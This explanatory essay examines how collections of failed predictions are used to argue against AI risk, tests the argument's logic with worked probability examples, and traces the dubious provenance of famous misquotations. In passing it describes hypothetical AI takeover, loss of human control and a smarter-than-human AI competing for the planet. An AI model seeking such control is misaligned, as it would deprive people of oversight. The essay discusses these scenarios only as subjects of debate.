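# Lists of failed predictions as an argument against AI risk

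## What are the lists of wrong predictions, and how do they become an argument against AI risk?

A failed-prediction list collects past predictions chosen because they turned out wrong. The entries range from experts' claims ruling out passenger aircraft to newspapers' fears about the bicycle. People compiled the best-known lists as entertainment. In recent years, some investors, officials, researchers and columnists have used them to argue against AI risk, the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, up to extinction or permanent loss of control. They argue that people have often forecast disasters that did not happen, and that the forecasts about AI are the same kind of mistake.

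### From joke books to newspaper clippings

Two books from the early 1980s are typical of the genre. The first was *Facts and Fallacies* (1981), by the British writers Chris Morgan and David Langford, subtitled "A Book of Definitive Mistakes and Misguided Predictions". Its chapters cover subjects including the arts, aviation, medicine, space flight, "World's End" and brewing. Much of the book consists of mistaken claims rather than predictions, such as Aristotle's explanation of why birds never urinate and Archbishop Ussher's dating of the Creation to 4004 BC. Its forecasts include one by the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, who conceded after the Wright brothers' flights that an aircraft might carry a pilot but held that it would never carry a passenger too.

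Langford described how the book came about in an appeal to science-fiction readers, now on the website Ansible. A publisher had heard a few of these stories on the telephone and wanted "a collection of these silly predictions". Langford asked readers to post in anything suitable and promised them a place in the acknowledgements. (In the introduction to the 2017 ebook, Langford admitted that at least one item in the first edition was a hoax.)

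The American counterpart was *The Experts Speak* (1984), by Victor Navasky, the editor of *The Nation*, and Christopher Cerf, a humorist who had helped launch *National Lampoon* and *Sesame Street*. Navasky gathered material in the same way. In *Navasky's Satire*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader gave the postal address to which newspaper readers could send "examples of failed expertise". Penguin Random House advertised the revised edition of *The Experts Speak* (1998) as having a couple of thousand entries. One is the economist Irving Fisher's remark, in October 1929, that stocks had reached "a permanently high plateau". Another is a record company's rejection of the Beatles on the grounds that guitar groups were on the way out.

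Cerf and Navasky presented all this as the research of an "Institute of Expertology", and the joke depended on the method. In *A surge in punditry* (Los Angeles Times, 2008), they recalled that their researchers had failed to find "a single expert who was right", although in theory experts might be right half the time. They did find one for their sequel, on the Iraq war. Cerf told Bill Moyers Journal (2008) that the book ended with Dick Cheney, who had predicted in 1994 that an American army in Baghdad would get caught between Sunnis and Shiites and might stay for years.

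Others drew lessons from lists of wrong predictions well before anyone applied them to AI. Herbert London's *The end of the world is not nigh* (1999) collects "futurist howlers" from two centuries as advice for professional futurists, and concludes that the culture of pessimism is "patently false".

The collection that matters most to the AI debate is Pessimists Archive, a website, newsletter and Twitter account by the writer Louis Anslow that reproduces old press clippings about technologies that were then new. Its stated purpose is to cure "fear of the new" by looking back at "fear of the old", and it thanks sponsors who support it in the name of "encouraging and defending technological progress". Unlike the two joke books, then, it has a cause to promote. A guest essay in the South African Daily Maverick described the clippings as having their alarmed passages marked in yellow. Anslow's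 author page at Freethink shows that his subjects include manufactured ice and the arcade game Pac-Man, which a US surgeon general once thought could make children violent. Some of the old fears had consequences. By 1936 several American cities had banned radios in cars, according to a piece on the archive by HumanProgress, a website about long-run improvements in living standards.

### Four kinds of wrong prediction

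The entries on these lists are wrong in different ways, and it helps to have a name for each.

- A doubt is a prediction that a technology will not work or will not matter. In 1957 the radio pioneer Lee De Forest called a crewed return trip to the Moon "a wild dream worthy of Jules Verne", an item in Ansible.
- A warning is a prediction that a technology or trend will do serious harm. HumanProgress quotes a *New York Times* article of 1881 on bicycles as "the most dangerous thing to life and property ever invented".
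- A promise is a prediction that a technology will arrive or succeed by some date. Nader recalls scientists in the 1950s saying that the coming atomic energy would be "too cheap to meter".
- A prophecy is a prediction that the world will end, usually on religious or numerological grounds. Langford's appeal in Ansible gives nine years between 1874 and 1953 in which students of the Great Pyramid expected the end.

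Collections differ in their mix of warnings, doubts and misjudged promises. The entries that the two books' publishers chose to advertise are mostly doubts and misjudged promises. Pessimists Archive contains mostly warnings, though it also includes a 1987 headline about students leaving computer courses as the computer "fad fades", which is a doubt.

Warnings and prophecies can sound alike, but they rest on different grounds. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968) was a warning, however apocalyptic its tone, because he based it on population growth and food supply. Critics who call people worried about AI a "cult", as several of those below do, are in effect treating AI risk as a prophecy. They need a separate argument for that, because a forecast can be wrong without being based on the kind of reasoning that derives a date from a pyramid.

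### The lists turned on AI

The most widely read use of a list of failed predictions against AI risk is probably *Why AI Will Save the World*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). Andreessen wrote that "every new technology that matters", from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic, and pointed readers to Pessimists Archive, whose history "makes the pattern vividly clear". He also conceded, in a passage that people who quote the essay tend to leave out, that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so a panic does not mean there is "nothing to be concerned about". In his account, a panic inflates a possibly legitimate concern until nobody can think about it clearly. When he argues that AI will not kill everyone, he relies little on the history of panics and mainly on the claim that software has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.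 The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, annotating a copy of the essay, asked in the margin whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people were in Pessimists Archive.

The Pessimists Archive newsletter prints Andreessen's sentence as one of three endorsements. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng called the Archive a great website and wondered, once the alarm over human extinction had passed, "if statements about that will be featured on this website too". Ng still held this view in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), where he described AI takeover scenarios as "based less on science than science fiction" and traced some of the fear to companies that wanted regulation to burden their competitors.

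The remaining endorsement comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who found the archive "invaluable in putting today's tech moral panics in historical perspective". He was writing about technology panics in general, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as his case on AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker called most doomer scenarios "preposterous", under a heading which grants that the dangers of AI are real. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged Pinker to a debate, set out Pinker's arguments and answered them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). The first argument, as Alexander quotes it, is that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This argument does not rely on past failed predictions. Alexander replied with a short failed-prediction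 list of his own, made up of Pinker's doubts about AI progress, including a 2023 remark about ChatGPT, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Pinker answered at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

James Lewis, then a senior vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the argument more bluntly in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. Lewis called AI "the latest in a series of panics" and said that all of them had "proven to be wrong". The list that follows includes a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine, fears from the early 1970s that the planet could not support four billion people, peak oil, and a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. From this Lewis moved straight to motives, writing, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not".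 But a pandemic did arrive almost at once and, by Lewis's own figure, killed seven million people, so the pundit correctly predicted a deadly pandemic but overestimated the death toll. Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which in Lewis's view did pose a real existential threat.

Several writers have compared AI risk with a single famous failed prediction. Archie McKenzie's guest post for Pessimists Archive, *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), opens with a line from Paul Ehrlich, who warned of overpopulation: "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". The line could be mistaken for one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher best known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. McKenzie added that belief in Ehrlich's forecast did harm, through forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and predicted that "history will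 prove Yudkowsky just as wrong as Ehrlich". In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) made the same comparison and extended it to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1970s study that used computer simulations to support similar fears. Recht's conclusion is less reassuring than McKenzie's, though. He reads the AI forecasts as plans for what the companies want to build, and thinks those wishes "are what should scare us".

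More such lists appeared in the autumn of 2026, including three within a week in September. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) listed H. G. Wells, Arnold Toynbee and the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who in 1979 thought a nuclear third world war was coming and saw no way to prevent it. Mueller noted that today's forecasters are more careful. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade can say, if nothing happens, that they were 90 per cent right. *AI alarmism is all too human*, by the columnist George Pitcher (2026), ran under the line "the tech timeline is littered with apocalyptic warnings".

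The purest example is an Issues & Insights editorial, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). It opens with quotations from Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, on AI, Greta Thunberg on climate, and Ehrlich on famine. The editors say they would be concerned "if we hadn't heard countless predictions" of ruin before, and they give no other reason in the opening. The quotations match partly because of how the editors present Coxon's. They have him saying "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", but the post they go on to quote says that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could".

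One prominent statement resembles these lists but cites a failed prediction about AI itself. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025), declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He was referring to the prediction that one leading model would improve itself rapidly and leave the rest behind. Instead, Sacks wrote, the top models were clustering at similar levels, overtaking one another and specialising. His statement includes the caveat that the race "is highly dynamic so this could change". The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted it with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Whether an argument of this kind succeeds depends on evidence about AI, and the history of other technologies has little bearing on it.

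### The argument in five steps

Few of these writers spell out how they get from the list to the conclusion. Written out in full, the reasoning goes something like this:

1. The failures on the list happened. People made these predictions, and the predictions were wrong.
2. The failures are typical of predictions of their kind.
3. AI risk is a prediction of the same kind.
4. So AI risk is probably false.
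5. So people may dismiss it.

In forecasting, a reference class is the set of past cases with which one compares a new case, and a base rate is the share of those cases that turn out a given way. Step 2 is a claim about the base rate, that most predictions like these fail. Step 3 puts AI risk in the reference class, and step 4 applies the base rate to it. The procedure itself is respectable. Insurers price new drivers' policies this way, and Nader, in the same column that publicised Navasky's book, advised readers to ask how accurate the experts on each side of a controversy had been in the past.

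The people quoted above do not all take the same steps. Lewis asserts step 2 in its strongest form, that all the panics were wrong, and then treats step 5 as settled. The Issues & Insights editors go from the first step to the last in one sentence. Andreessen accepts something like steps 2 and 3 but, in his remark about legitimate concerns, declines to base step 4 on them. Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone, because people do not ordinarily ignore a danger just because it is improbable. Homeowners, for example, buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down.

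A better version of the argument is about how common alarm is rather than how often predictions come true. People are alarmed by almost every new technology, so alarm is little help in identifying the dangerous ones. The history of communications supports this well. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* begins in the 1470s with Filippo de Strata, a monk near Venice who complained to the Doge that young girls were learning sin from cheap printed copies of Ovid. Socrates had feared that writing would weaken the memory. In the 1930s the popular press expected radio to produce a generation of feeble, unsociable children, and television, the internet and smartphones later caused similar alarm.

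This version of the argument is even stronger if something other than danger explains the alarm. Lewis points out that frightening stories draw larger audiences than happy ones. Andreessen argues that the campaign for AI regulation includes both what economists call "Baptists", who sincerely want regulation, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from it. If people would warn about even a harmless technology to get attention or money, a warning is weak evidence of harm.

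An example with invented numbers shows how weak a signal alarm can be. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new technologies do grave harm, and that people raise the alarm about all 5 and about 90 of the 95 harmless ones. The chance that a technology they raise the alarm about will do grave harm is then 5 in 95, or about 5.3 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for any new technology. If they had raised the alarm about only 5 of the harmless ones, the chance would be 50 per cent. Alarm this common is almost worthless as evidence of danger. People who worry about AI ought to grant this, and they cannot expect the amount of concern to persuade anyone.

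Counting past false alarms is a good argument only if the alarms are much alike. A monk who sold handwritten books had an obvious reason to dislike printers. With AI, as Transformer observes, dire warnings also come from the companies that build it. Those companies may be acting as Andreessen's Bootleggers, or they may have inside knowledge, and we can't tell which by counting past alarms. A reader commenting on the article similarly objects that Plato was wrong about writing, but the critics of algorithmic social media were "essentially correct".

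Even if its assumptions hold, the better version is too weak to support steps 4 and 5. In the example, the chance of grave harm was 5 per cent before the alarm and stayed at about 5 per cent after it. A lower figure for AI would need a different argument, such as Andreessen's claim that software has no goals or Pinker's account of intelligence.

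## Do the failed predictions point towards safety or towards danger?

Many of the predictions on the lists had nothing to do with harm. Some were doubts about what a technology could do, and their failure, if it has any bearing on AI, suggests that AI may turn out stronger than sceptics expect. Others were promises that a technology would arrive soon, and their failure suggests that AI may come later than enthusiasts expect. Only the failed warnings of harm bear directly on whether AI will do damage.

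| Kind of failure | The error people made | What it suggests about AI, if anything |
|---|---|---|
| Failed doubt | They underrated a technology | Be less sure that AI will stay weak |
| Failed promise | They expected it too soon | Be less sure of early dates |
| Failed warning | They expected harm that never came | Be less sure of harm, if the old case resembles AI |
| Failed prophecy | They trusted a method with no power to predict | Nothing, unless the case for AI risk relies on such a method |

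The risk of an AI catastrophe by some date is the chance that AI becomes powerful enough by then, multiplied by the chance that AI that powerful causes the catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the first chance at 50 per cent and the second at 10 per cent, which makes the risk 5 per cent. After reading a list of predicted AI advances that didn't happen on time, this person might halve the first figure, lowering the risk to 2.5 per cent. After reading a list of things AI did despite predictions that it couldn't, they might raise the first figure to 80 per cent, and the risk to 8 per cent. Neither list gives them a reason to change the second figure.

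The "world market for maybe five computers" is a poor example to quote to calm people about AI, because the mistake, whether or not anyone made it, would have been to underrate computers. Tyler Cowen drew the right lesson from a failed doubt in a passage reprinted in *AI #45*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter on AI. Many experts in early 2020 thought that a Covid vaccine would take years, but effective ones were available within a year. AI, Cowen wrote, had also surprised most people in little more than a year, and theories of sudden leaps "should therefore rise in status". Mowshowitz replied that Cowen should extend this reasoning to what happens after AI overtakes people, where Cowen still assumed that life would go on much as before.

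Failed promises do suggest that AI will arrive later than predicted, and Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has used them to argue this. According to Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs*, LeCun told Axios that AI researchers have a long history of being too optimistic about when machines will become more intelligent than people, and concluded that human-level AI is not coming soon. The history is real, but it is weak evidence about how much longer the wait will be, because researchers would have missed the same early dates whether the goal was a century away or just slightly further off than they thought. LeCun's other reason, that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning", is about particular systems, and new models can make it outdated within months. Even if AI does come late, the delay makes it safer only to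 the extent that people use the extra time.

### Rutherford's moonshine

People who worry about AI also have a favourite failed prediction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, describes it in *Human Compatible* (2019). Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms. A day later, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argues that experts who rule out superhuman AI could be proved wrong just as suddenly.

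Rutherford was speaking on 11 September 1933, at the British Association's meeting in Leicester. Physicists had recently learned to split atoms by firing protons at them. A single hit could release more energy than the proton had carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. The next morning, *The Times* reported Rutherford as saying that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine". Szilard read about the speech and thought it over while walking through London. Neutrons, discovered only the year before, have no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, one split atom would lead to two more, those to four, and so on, releasing an enormous amount of energy.

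The details don't fit the moral neatly. Nobody had proposed a chain reaction when Rutherford spoke, so he cannot have declared one impossible, as he does in some retellings. He was right about proton bombardment but wrong to speak as though no other method would be found. The one-day gap is based on Szilard's own memory of the walk. When Szilard had the idea, he didn't know of an element that would make it work. Scientists discovered uranium fission at the end of 1938, and the first self-sustaining chain reaction followed in December 1942, nine years after the "moonshine" speech.

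Even so, the case illustrates that experts who say a thing cannot be done usually mean that no known method will do it. That limit applies to AI as well, because nobody can assess a method that nobody has thought of yet. But the example cannot show that superhuman AI is coming, since experts have also correctly called many things impossible, such as perpetual motion. During the cryptocurrency boom, enthusiasts defended their coins by pointing out that critics had doubted earlier inventions too. *AI #45* recounts that the journalist Derek Thompson liked to replace "crypto" in such sentences with "styrofoam cup with taped string", which shows that the same defence could be made of something that will not change the world.

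Rutherford's mistake is not evidence of danger either. He would have been just as wrong if atomic energy had led only to power stations and not also to bombs. Russell needs separate arguments that powerful AI would be hard to control, which he gives in the rest of *Human Compatible*.

### The coffee thread

The coffee example is at least the right kind of failure. Around New Year 2024, Daniel Jeffries, an author and futurist, posted a thread about "another technology that faced massive backlash in its time". Jeffries wrote that kings and queens saw coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and that they shut them down and taxed and arrested the owners. In parts of the Islamic world, powerful leaders condemned coffee as an intoxicant no different from alcohol. Coffee later became accepted, and people forgot that anyone had opposed it.

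Jeffries expected the same of AI. He thought every industry would benefit from it, and that the more people used it, the less they would think about the "doomer predictions of the end times". His stepmother was already using it to help with her writing, and a friend's five-year-old was making up stories with it. He predicted that within a decade children would wonder what the fuss had been about.

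This is mainly a forecast about opinion. Jeffries may well be right that people stop fearing what they use every day, but they can also get used to harmful things, as smokers did. He also drew his examples of forgotten fights (coffee, cars, refrigerators) from technologies that had won lasting acceptance. Several of the replies that Mowshowitz collected made this point with products that proved harmful. Johnathan Mannhart brought up Radithor, a drink that contained radium. The journalist Matthew Yglesias observed that one could have written the same mocking thread about people who worried about crack in the 1980s, or about the mass marketing of oxycodone. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a parent asking an engineer whether a new bridge was safe to drive the children across. It would be a very bad answer to compare fear of the bridge to fear of coffee instead of explaining the design and the calculations.

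Mowshowitz saw no chance that the fuss would be over within a decade, even if AI proved hugely beneficial. Mowshowitz did grant that the technology would spread one way or another, perhaps in as few as 15 years, and that people born then would be shocked that anyone had debated it. "The question is more like whether those people will be humans." (Mowshowitz also thinks that most coffee drinkers would be better off without coffee.)

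Jeffries's later article, *Technophobia has a body count*, is about activists who, according to the summary on Jeffries's author page at Freethink, push scary headlines about predicted harms and ignore the good things that people stand to lose. Andrew Ng had made a similar point about typewriters, shuddering at how much poorer and less informed the world would be if "Typewriter Doomers" had persuaded governments to allow only safe ones. This argument seems to me more serious than the one from coffee, because false alarms do harm people. It is a reason to consider what we could lose by acting on a warning, but it doesn't help us tell which warnings are false.

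LeCun shared Jeffries's thread with the comment "Who knew that coffee destroyed the fabric of society". Other posts from the same weeks, collected in *Yann LeCun Tweets*, treat jazz, typewriters and free public libraries the same way. A 1910 newspaper had called the libraries almost as much of a menace as opium joints. LeCun also asked readers for their "typewriter P(doom)". P(doom) is the probability that a person assigns to an AI catastrophe.

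A few weeks later LeCun recalled that in 1995 Patrick Hayes had founded a Simon Newcomb Award for the silliest argument against the possibility of AI, named after the astronomer who had ruled out flying machines. LeCun proposed a companion, the "DeTuring Award", for people who keep "trying (and failing)" to put the public off computers with frightening talk of risks that LeCun considers imaginary. The first prize is for doubting that AI can work and the second is for exaggerating its dangers, so the doubters' mistakes don't show that the warnings are wrong. Failing to deter people doesn't show that either, since someone who warned smokers in 1930 was right but failed to deter them. LeCun has to show separately that the risks are imaginary, and he does offer reasons that don't depend on past false alarms. One is that people build AI, so it is not a natural phenomenon beyond their control,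 and those who fear it are really afraid of other people and of whether institutions will do the right thing.

### Alexander's halibut

Scott Alexander answered the thread in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He wrote that people give an example of a worry that came to nothing and conclude that worries about AI will also come to nothing. He compared this with arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly thought that halibut were not.

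Alexander considered two principles that might lie behind the coffee argument and found problems with both. The first is that most technologies do not go wrong, but people who use the argument also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. The second is that the world never ends, but the people who feared overpopulation expected many deaths, not everyone's. Alexander thought that plenty of prophecies of mass death had come true, and named the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. This is the weakest passage in the essay, because the fact that those disasters happened does not show that anybody predicted them. A commenter objected that a determined sceptic would deny that anyone had foreseen them far enough ahead to count.

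Alexander then applied the same criticism to his own side. He had once enjoyed Russell's story about Rutherford, but he now saw that it had the same form. A hostile paraphrase would be "at least one thing was possible, therefore superintelligent AI is possible." He could not see why this was any better than the coffee argument, or even the halibut one, so he looked for an interpretation that would make both sides' arguments reasonable.

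On the first reading, the example shows that people have been confidently wrong before, so an opponent should be less confident. Alexander replied that telling someone about a lottery winner can't make them less sure of losing. A single counterexample refutes only a claim of complete certainty, which hardly anyone makes about AI.

I think Alexander gave up on this reading too early. A single case can show that an inference is unreliable, even if it cannot settle the conclusion. The Rutherford example is a fair reply to "a great expert says it is impossible, so it is", and the coffee example is a fair reply to "people are frightened, so there must be a danger". Neither reply works once the other side gives reasons of its own. But Rutherford overlooked methods not yet invented, and anyone who says what AI can never do could make the same mistake, while whatever made coffee harmless to drink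 has no counterpart in AI.

On the second reading, the coffee example is meant to remind the listener of marijuana, violent video games and other past panics, and so of the rule that worries usually prove unfounded. Alexander answered with cases where people had worried too little, among them tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the tensions in Europe before 1914. To use the rule, one would have to show that unfounded panics are more common than cases like these, a task he placed "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'". Arguments about bias have the same problem. If people tend to worry too much, they may also tend to ignore whatever is frightening to think about or expensive to fix, and someone would have to find out which tendency is stronger.

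Finally, the example might be one modest piece of evidence among many. Alexander compared it to the claim that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. Nobody thinks tanks alone will decide the war, but a reader could reasonably become a little more confident of a Russian victory and wait for more evidence. How much more confident depends on how the writer chose the tanks. If a hundred factors matter and the sides are roughly matched, a writer looking for Russian advantages is bound to find some, so the tanks are almost no evidence. They would count for slightly more if the writer had picked one of the hundred factors at random. Jeffries did not pick coffee at random, and Alexander thought even a random case would hardly matter, because there is so much better evidence about whether particular things are dangerous.

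Alexander ended without an answer and asked readers to tell him when he argued this way himself. He added in a footnote that it was not even foolish to fear coffee houses would foster revolution.

### What the commenters said in coffee's defence

Some of Alexander's readers found more in the argument than he had. One took its point to be that we should distrust experts because they were wrong about something similar. Another pointed out that the people blamed in the thread were monarchs, who were not experts on coffee. A third thought that the argument worked against important people who panic about things they do not understand, but not against Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. For them the closer precedent would be the Manhattan Project scientists who feared that their bomb could lead to human extinction. In any case, distrust of experts applies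 equally to an expert who says that AI is safe.

A commenter made the more promising suggestion that people are applying a rule about salesmen, that threats usually come to nothing when the person describing them gains from being believed. The commenter cited Herman Melville's story "The Lightning-Rod Man", about a salesman who calls at houses during thunderstorms. This would explain why Alexander's opponents seemed so hurt by his counterexamples. They thought of the rule as hard-won wisdom, and he was telling them that it did not give a clear answer. The rule is a good one for dealing with strangers at the door, but lightning does strike houses, and people can't judge whether a lightning rod works from the fact that the salesman earns a commission.

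Another commenter defended a similar argument to the coffee one, in which people answer complaints about the young by quoting Plato making the same complaints. (Other readers said that the usual quotation is a fake.) The commenter's reasoning was that nobody can tell the ancient complaint from a modern one. If elders always describe the young in the same words, their words are no evidence of decline, and one needs proper measurements. This is the strongest defence anyone gave of the coffee argument, and it suggests testing whether a reader could mistake a warning about AI for an old warning about coffee. A reader probably could for some complaints, such as that a new technology corrupts the young, but not for the main one. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made this point when he objected to Ng's typewriter comparison that nobody had feared typewriters would become a "smarter-than-human species"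 and compete with people for control of the planet.

One commenter argued that a prediction of AI doom should make doom seem less likely, because what people predict usually does not happen, and when something big does happen, usually nobody predicted it. The conclusion does not follow, even if both observations are true. Imagine 100 possible disasters, of which 10 will happen. Forecasters warn of 3 of those 10 and of 20 of the other 90. As the commenter observed, most warnings are false (20 of 23) and most real disasters come as a surprise (7 of 10). Yet a disaster with a warning has a 3 in 23 chance of happening, or 13 per cent, against 7 in 77, or 9 per cent, for one without. Warnings would be reassuring only if forecasters warned of a smaller share of the disasters that happen than of those that don't, and a list of failed predictions cannot show that they do.

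In a later discussion of the same argument, a reader defending the sceptics complained that both sides were cherry-picking. The reader wrote that sceptics claim people lean towards apocalyptic thinking and overestimate the threat from new things, not that technology has never done harm, and that rebutting this claim requires unbiased data. The demand is reasonable, but it applies just as much to the sceptics, who made the claim first.

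## Are the famous quotations real?

The argument from failed predictions begins with the claim that people really made the predictions on the list. For several of the best-known entries, nobody has been able to show that they did. Researchers have traced one of these, a remark about the US Patent Office, through more than a century of jokes, sermons, newspaper columns and reference books. It is the clearest example of how a compiler comes to print a prediction that nobody made.

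### "Everything that can be invented has been invented"

Charles Duell, who ran the Patent Office from 1898 to 1901, supposedly told President McKinley in 1899 to close it because "everything that can be invented has been invented". Samuel Sass looked for a source for the quotation in *A Patently False Patent Myth* (1989). Sass had been the librarian of a General Electric division for 31 years, and had once checked an older version of the story for a sceptical scientist. In that version, an official resigned from the Patent Office because he thought there was nothing left to invent.

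Eber Jeffery had already investigated the older story, in which an official resigns because he thinks nothing is left to invent, for a government records project, and published his findings in July 1940. In different versions, the official was an examiner, a congressman or Henry Ellsworth, the patent commissioner from 1835 to 1845. Jeffery found no evidence that anyone had resigned for that reason, but he found a sentence that could have started the rumour. In his report for 1843, Ellsworth wrote that the yearly progress of the arts "taxes our credulity" and seemed to foreshadow the time "when human improvement must end".

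Ellsworth did not mean the sentence literally. Conversable Economist, an economics blog that quotes Jeffery at length, shows that Ellsworth used the same report to ask Congress for a larger building and more equipment, and to predict advances in the telegraph, railways, medicine, sugar refining and farming. Jeffery took the sentence as a rhetorical flourish about how fast inventions were multiplying. When Ellsworth did resign, he gave private affairs as the reason and said he would have left sooner if the office had not needed rebuilding after a fire.

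The earliest known version of the legend dates from 1883. In *Anecdote Origin*, O'Toole (2023) quotes a New York journal, *The Electrician*, on a principal examiner who had decided "about forty years ago" that human inventiveness had reached its limit. In the story, he resigned and took up portrait painting because he thought vanity would keep it in demand. The date fits Ellsworth's rhetorical flourish of 1843, but Ellsworth was not a portrait painter, and O'Toole gives the story little credit because it names no one and appeared four decades after the supposed events.

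The famous wording appears in a joke in *Punch's Almanack* for 1899, reprinted in Barry Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented*. A genius calls at a publisher's office and asks for a clerk who can examine patents. "Quite unnecessary, Sir," says the office boy. "Everything that can be invented has been invented." Nobody knows whether, or how, this joke led to the line being attributed to a patent commissioner. A children's sermon of 1920 mentioned a resignation letter dated 1833, an advertising column of 1939 dated the resignation to 1883, and a newspaper editorial of 1957 said the director of the patent office had recommended its abolition in 1836.

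McKinley first appears in the story in 1976, when Richard Lesher of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote in a newspaper column that the director of the Patent Office had urged the president in 1899 to close the office. Five years later, Morgan and Langford printed almost the same sentence in *Facts and Fallacies*, without a source, and attributed it to an "average dimwitted official". Sass believed that the 1899 story began with their book, but Popik's discovery of the column shows that it is older. The wording is so close that Morgan and Langford probably took it from Lesher or from something he had also read.

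Neither version named the official. Cerf and Navasky named him as Duell in *The Experts Speak* (1984) and printed the line as if it came from his 1899 report to McKinley. Their endnote cites page 64 of Morgan and Langford. In autumn 1985, the TRW Corporation ran full-page advertisements in *Harper's* and *Business Week* with photographs of Duell and five other people who had allegedly made bad predictions. Sass asked TRW for the primary source, and its advertising manager referred him to the two books. Sass also wrote to Navasky, who did not reply.

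Any of these people could have read the 1899 report, which is only a few pages long. In it, Duell reported that the number of patents had grown from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899, about 3,000 more than in 1898. He quoted McKinley on the country's need for invention and asked Congress to improve the patent system. Popik also quotes Duell as saying in 1902 that he expected the new century to make all earlier inventions look "totally insignificant".

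Specialists repeated the line too. According to IPBiz's *Famous quotations that never were said* (2018), it appeared on the patent-law blog Patently-O and in a 2005 article in *Intellectual Property Today*. Corrections can also contain errors. Conversable Economist's otherwise careful account gets Sass's first name and employer wrong, calling him "Stephen" and saying he worked for General Motors.

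### Five computers and other doubts

The table shows how well supported the other often-repeated quotations are. "Unsupported" means nobody has produced a good record of the remark. This is a weaker finding than "invented", because someone may still find a record.

| Prediction | Kind | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Duell: nothing left to invent (1899) | Doubt | Invented |
| Watson: a world market for five computers (1943) | Doubt | Unsupported |
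| Gates: 640K of memory is enough (1981) | Doubt | Unsupported |
| Olsen: no reason for a computer in the home (1977) | Doubt | Some support, meaning disputed |
| Von Neumann: computing has reached its limits (1949) | Doubt | Unsupported, and usually cut short |
| *Time*: remote shopping will flop (1966) | Doubt | Genuine, but cut from context |
| *New York Times*: no flying machine for a million years (1903) | Doubt | Genuine |
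| *New York Times*: rockets cannot work in a vacuum (1920) | Doubt | Genuine |
| Lardner: fast trains will suffocate passengers | Warning | Unsupported |
| Bavarian medical board: trains cause delirium (about 1835) | Warning | Almost certainly invented |
| Wombs will fly out on fast trains | Warning | Unsupported |

Compilers usually credit the "five computers" remark to Thomas Watson, the chairman of IBM, in 1943. Fred Shapiro, who looks for the earliest records of quotations as editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, wrote in *Our Daily Bleg* that he had found no record of the remark before *Facts and Fallacies* in 1981. IBM traces the story to a stockholders' meeting in April 1953. Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., said there that the company had taken a paper plan for one model, the 701, to some 20 possible customers. It had expected orders for five machines and received orders for 18.

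IBM has an interest in this explanation, which only partly fits the quotation. It includes the number five, but it involves a different Watson and a different decade, and it doesn't mention a world market. Even so, no one has produced as much evidence for the quotation itself. A contributor to classiccmp (2010), a mailing list about old computers, thought five orders from one sales trip was an optimistic target for a machine that existed only on paper. The IEEE Computer Society's biography of the elder Watson calls the quotation "probably apocryphal".

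There is better evidence that people underestimated the demand for computers. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) quotes a 1969 lecture in which Lord Bowden recalled asking Douglas Hartree for advice after joining the manufacturer Ferranti in 1950. Hartree, who knew more than anyone in England about calculating machines, replied that the three computers then being built in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations the country would ever need. Bowden was speaking nearly two decades later, but he added that Hartree told the story of his mistake for the rest of his life. IBM made a similar but smaller mistake when it forecast sales of 50 for its 650 computer. It produced nearly 2,000, according to the Computer History Museum.

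Bill Gates is usually said to have remarked in 1981 that "640K ought to be enough for anybody", referring to the memory limit of early IBM personal computers. In 1997 he denied saying it, admitting to "some stupid things and some wrong things, but not that", according to Gizmodo's *7 Famous Quotes About the Future That Are Actually Fake*. His denial is weak evidence on its own, but Shapiro also searched for a source, found none, and considers the line "undoubtedly apocryphal".

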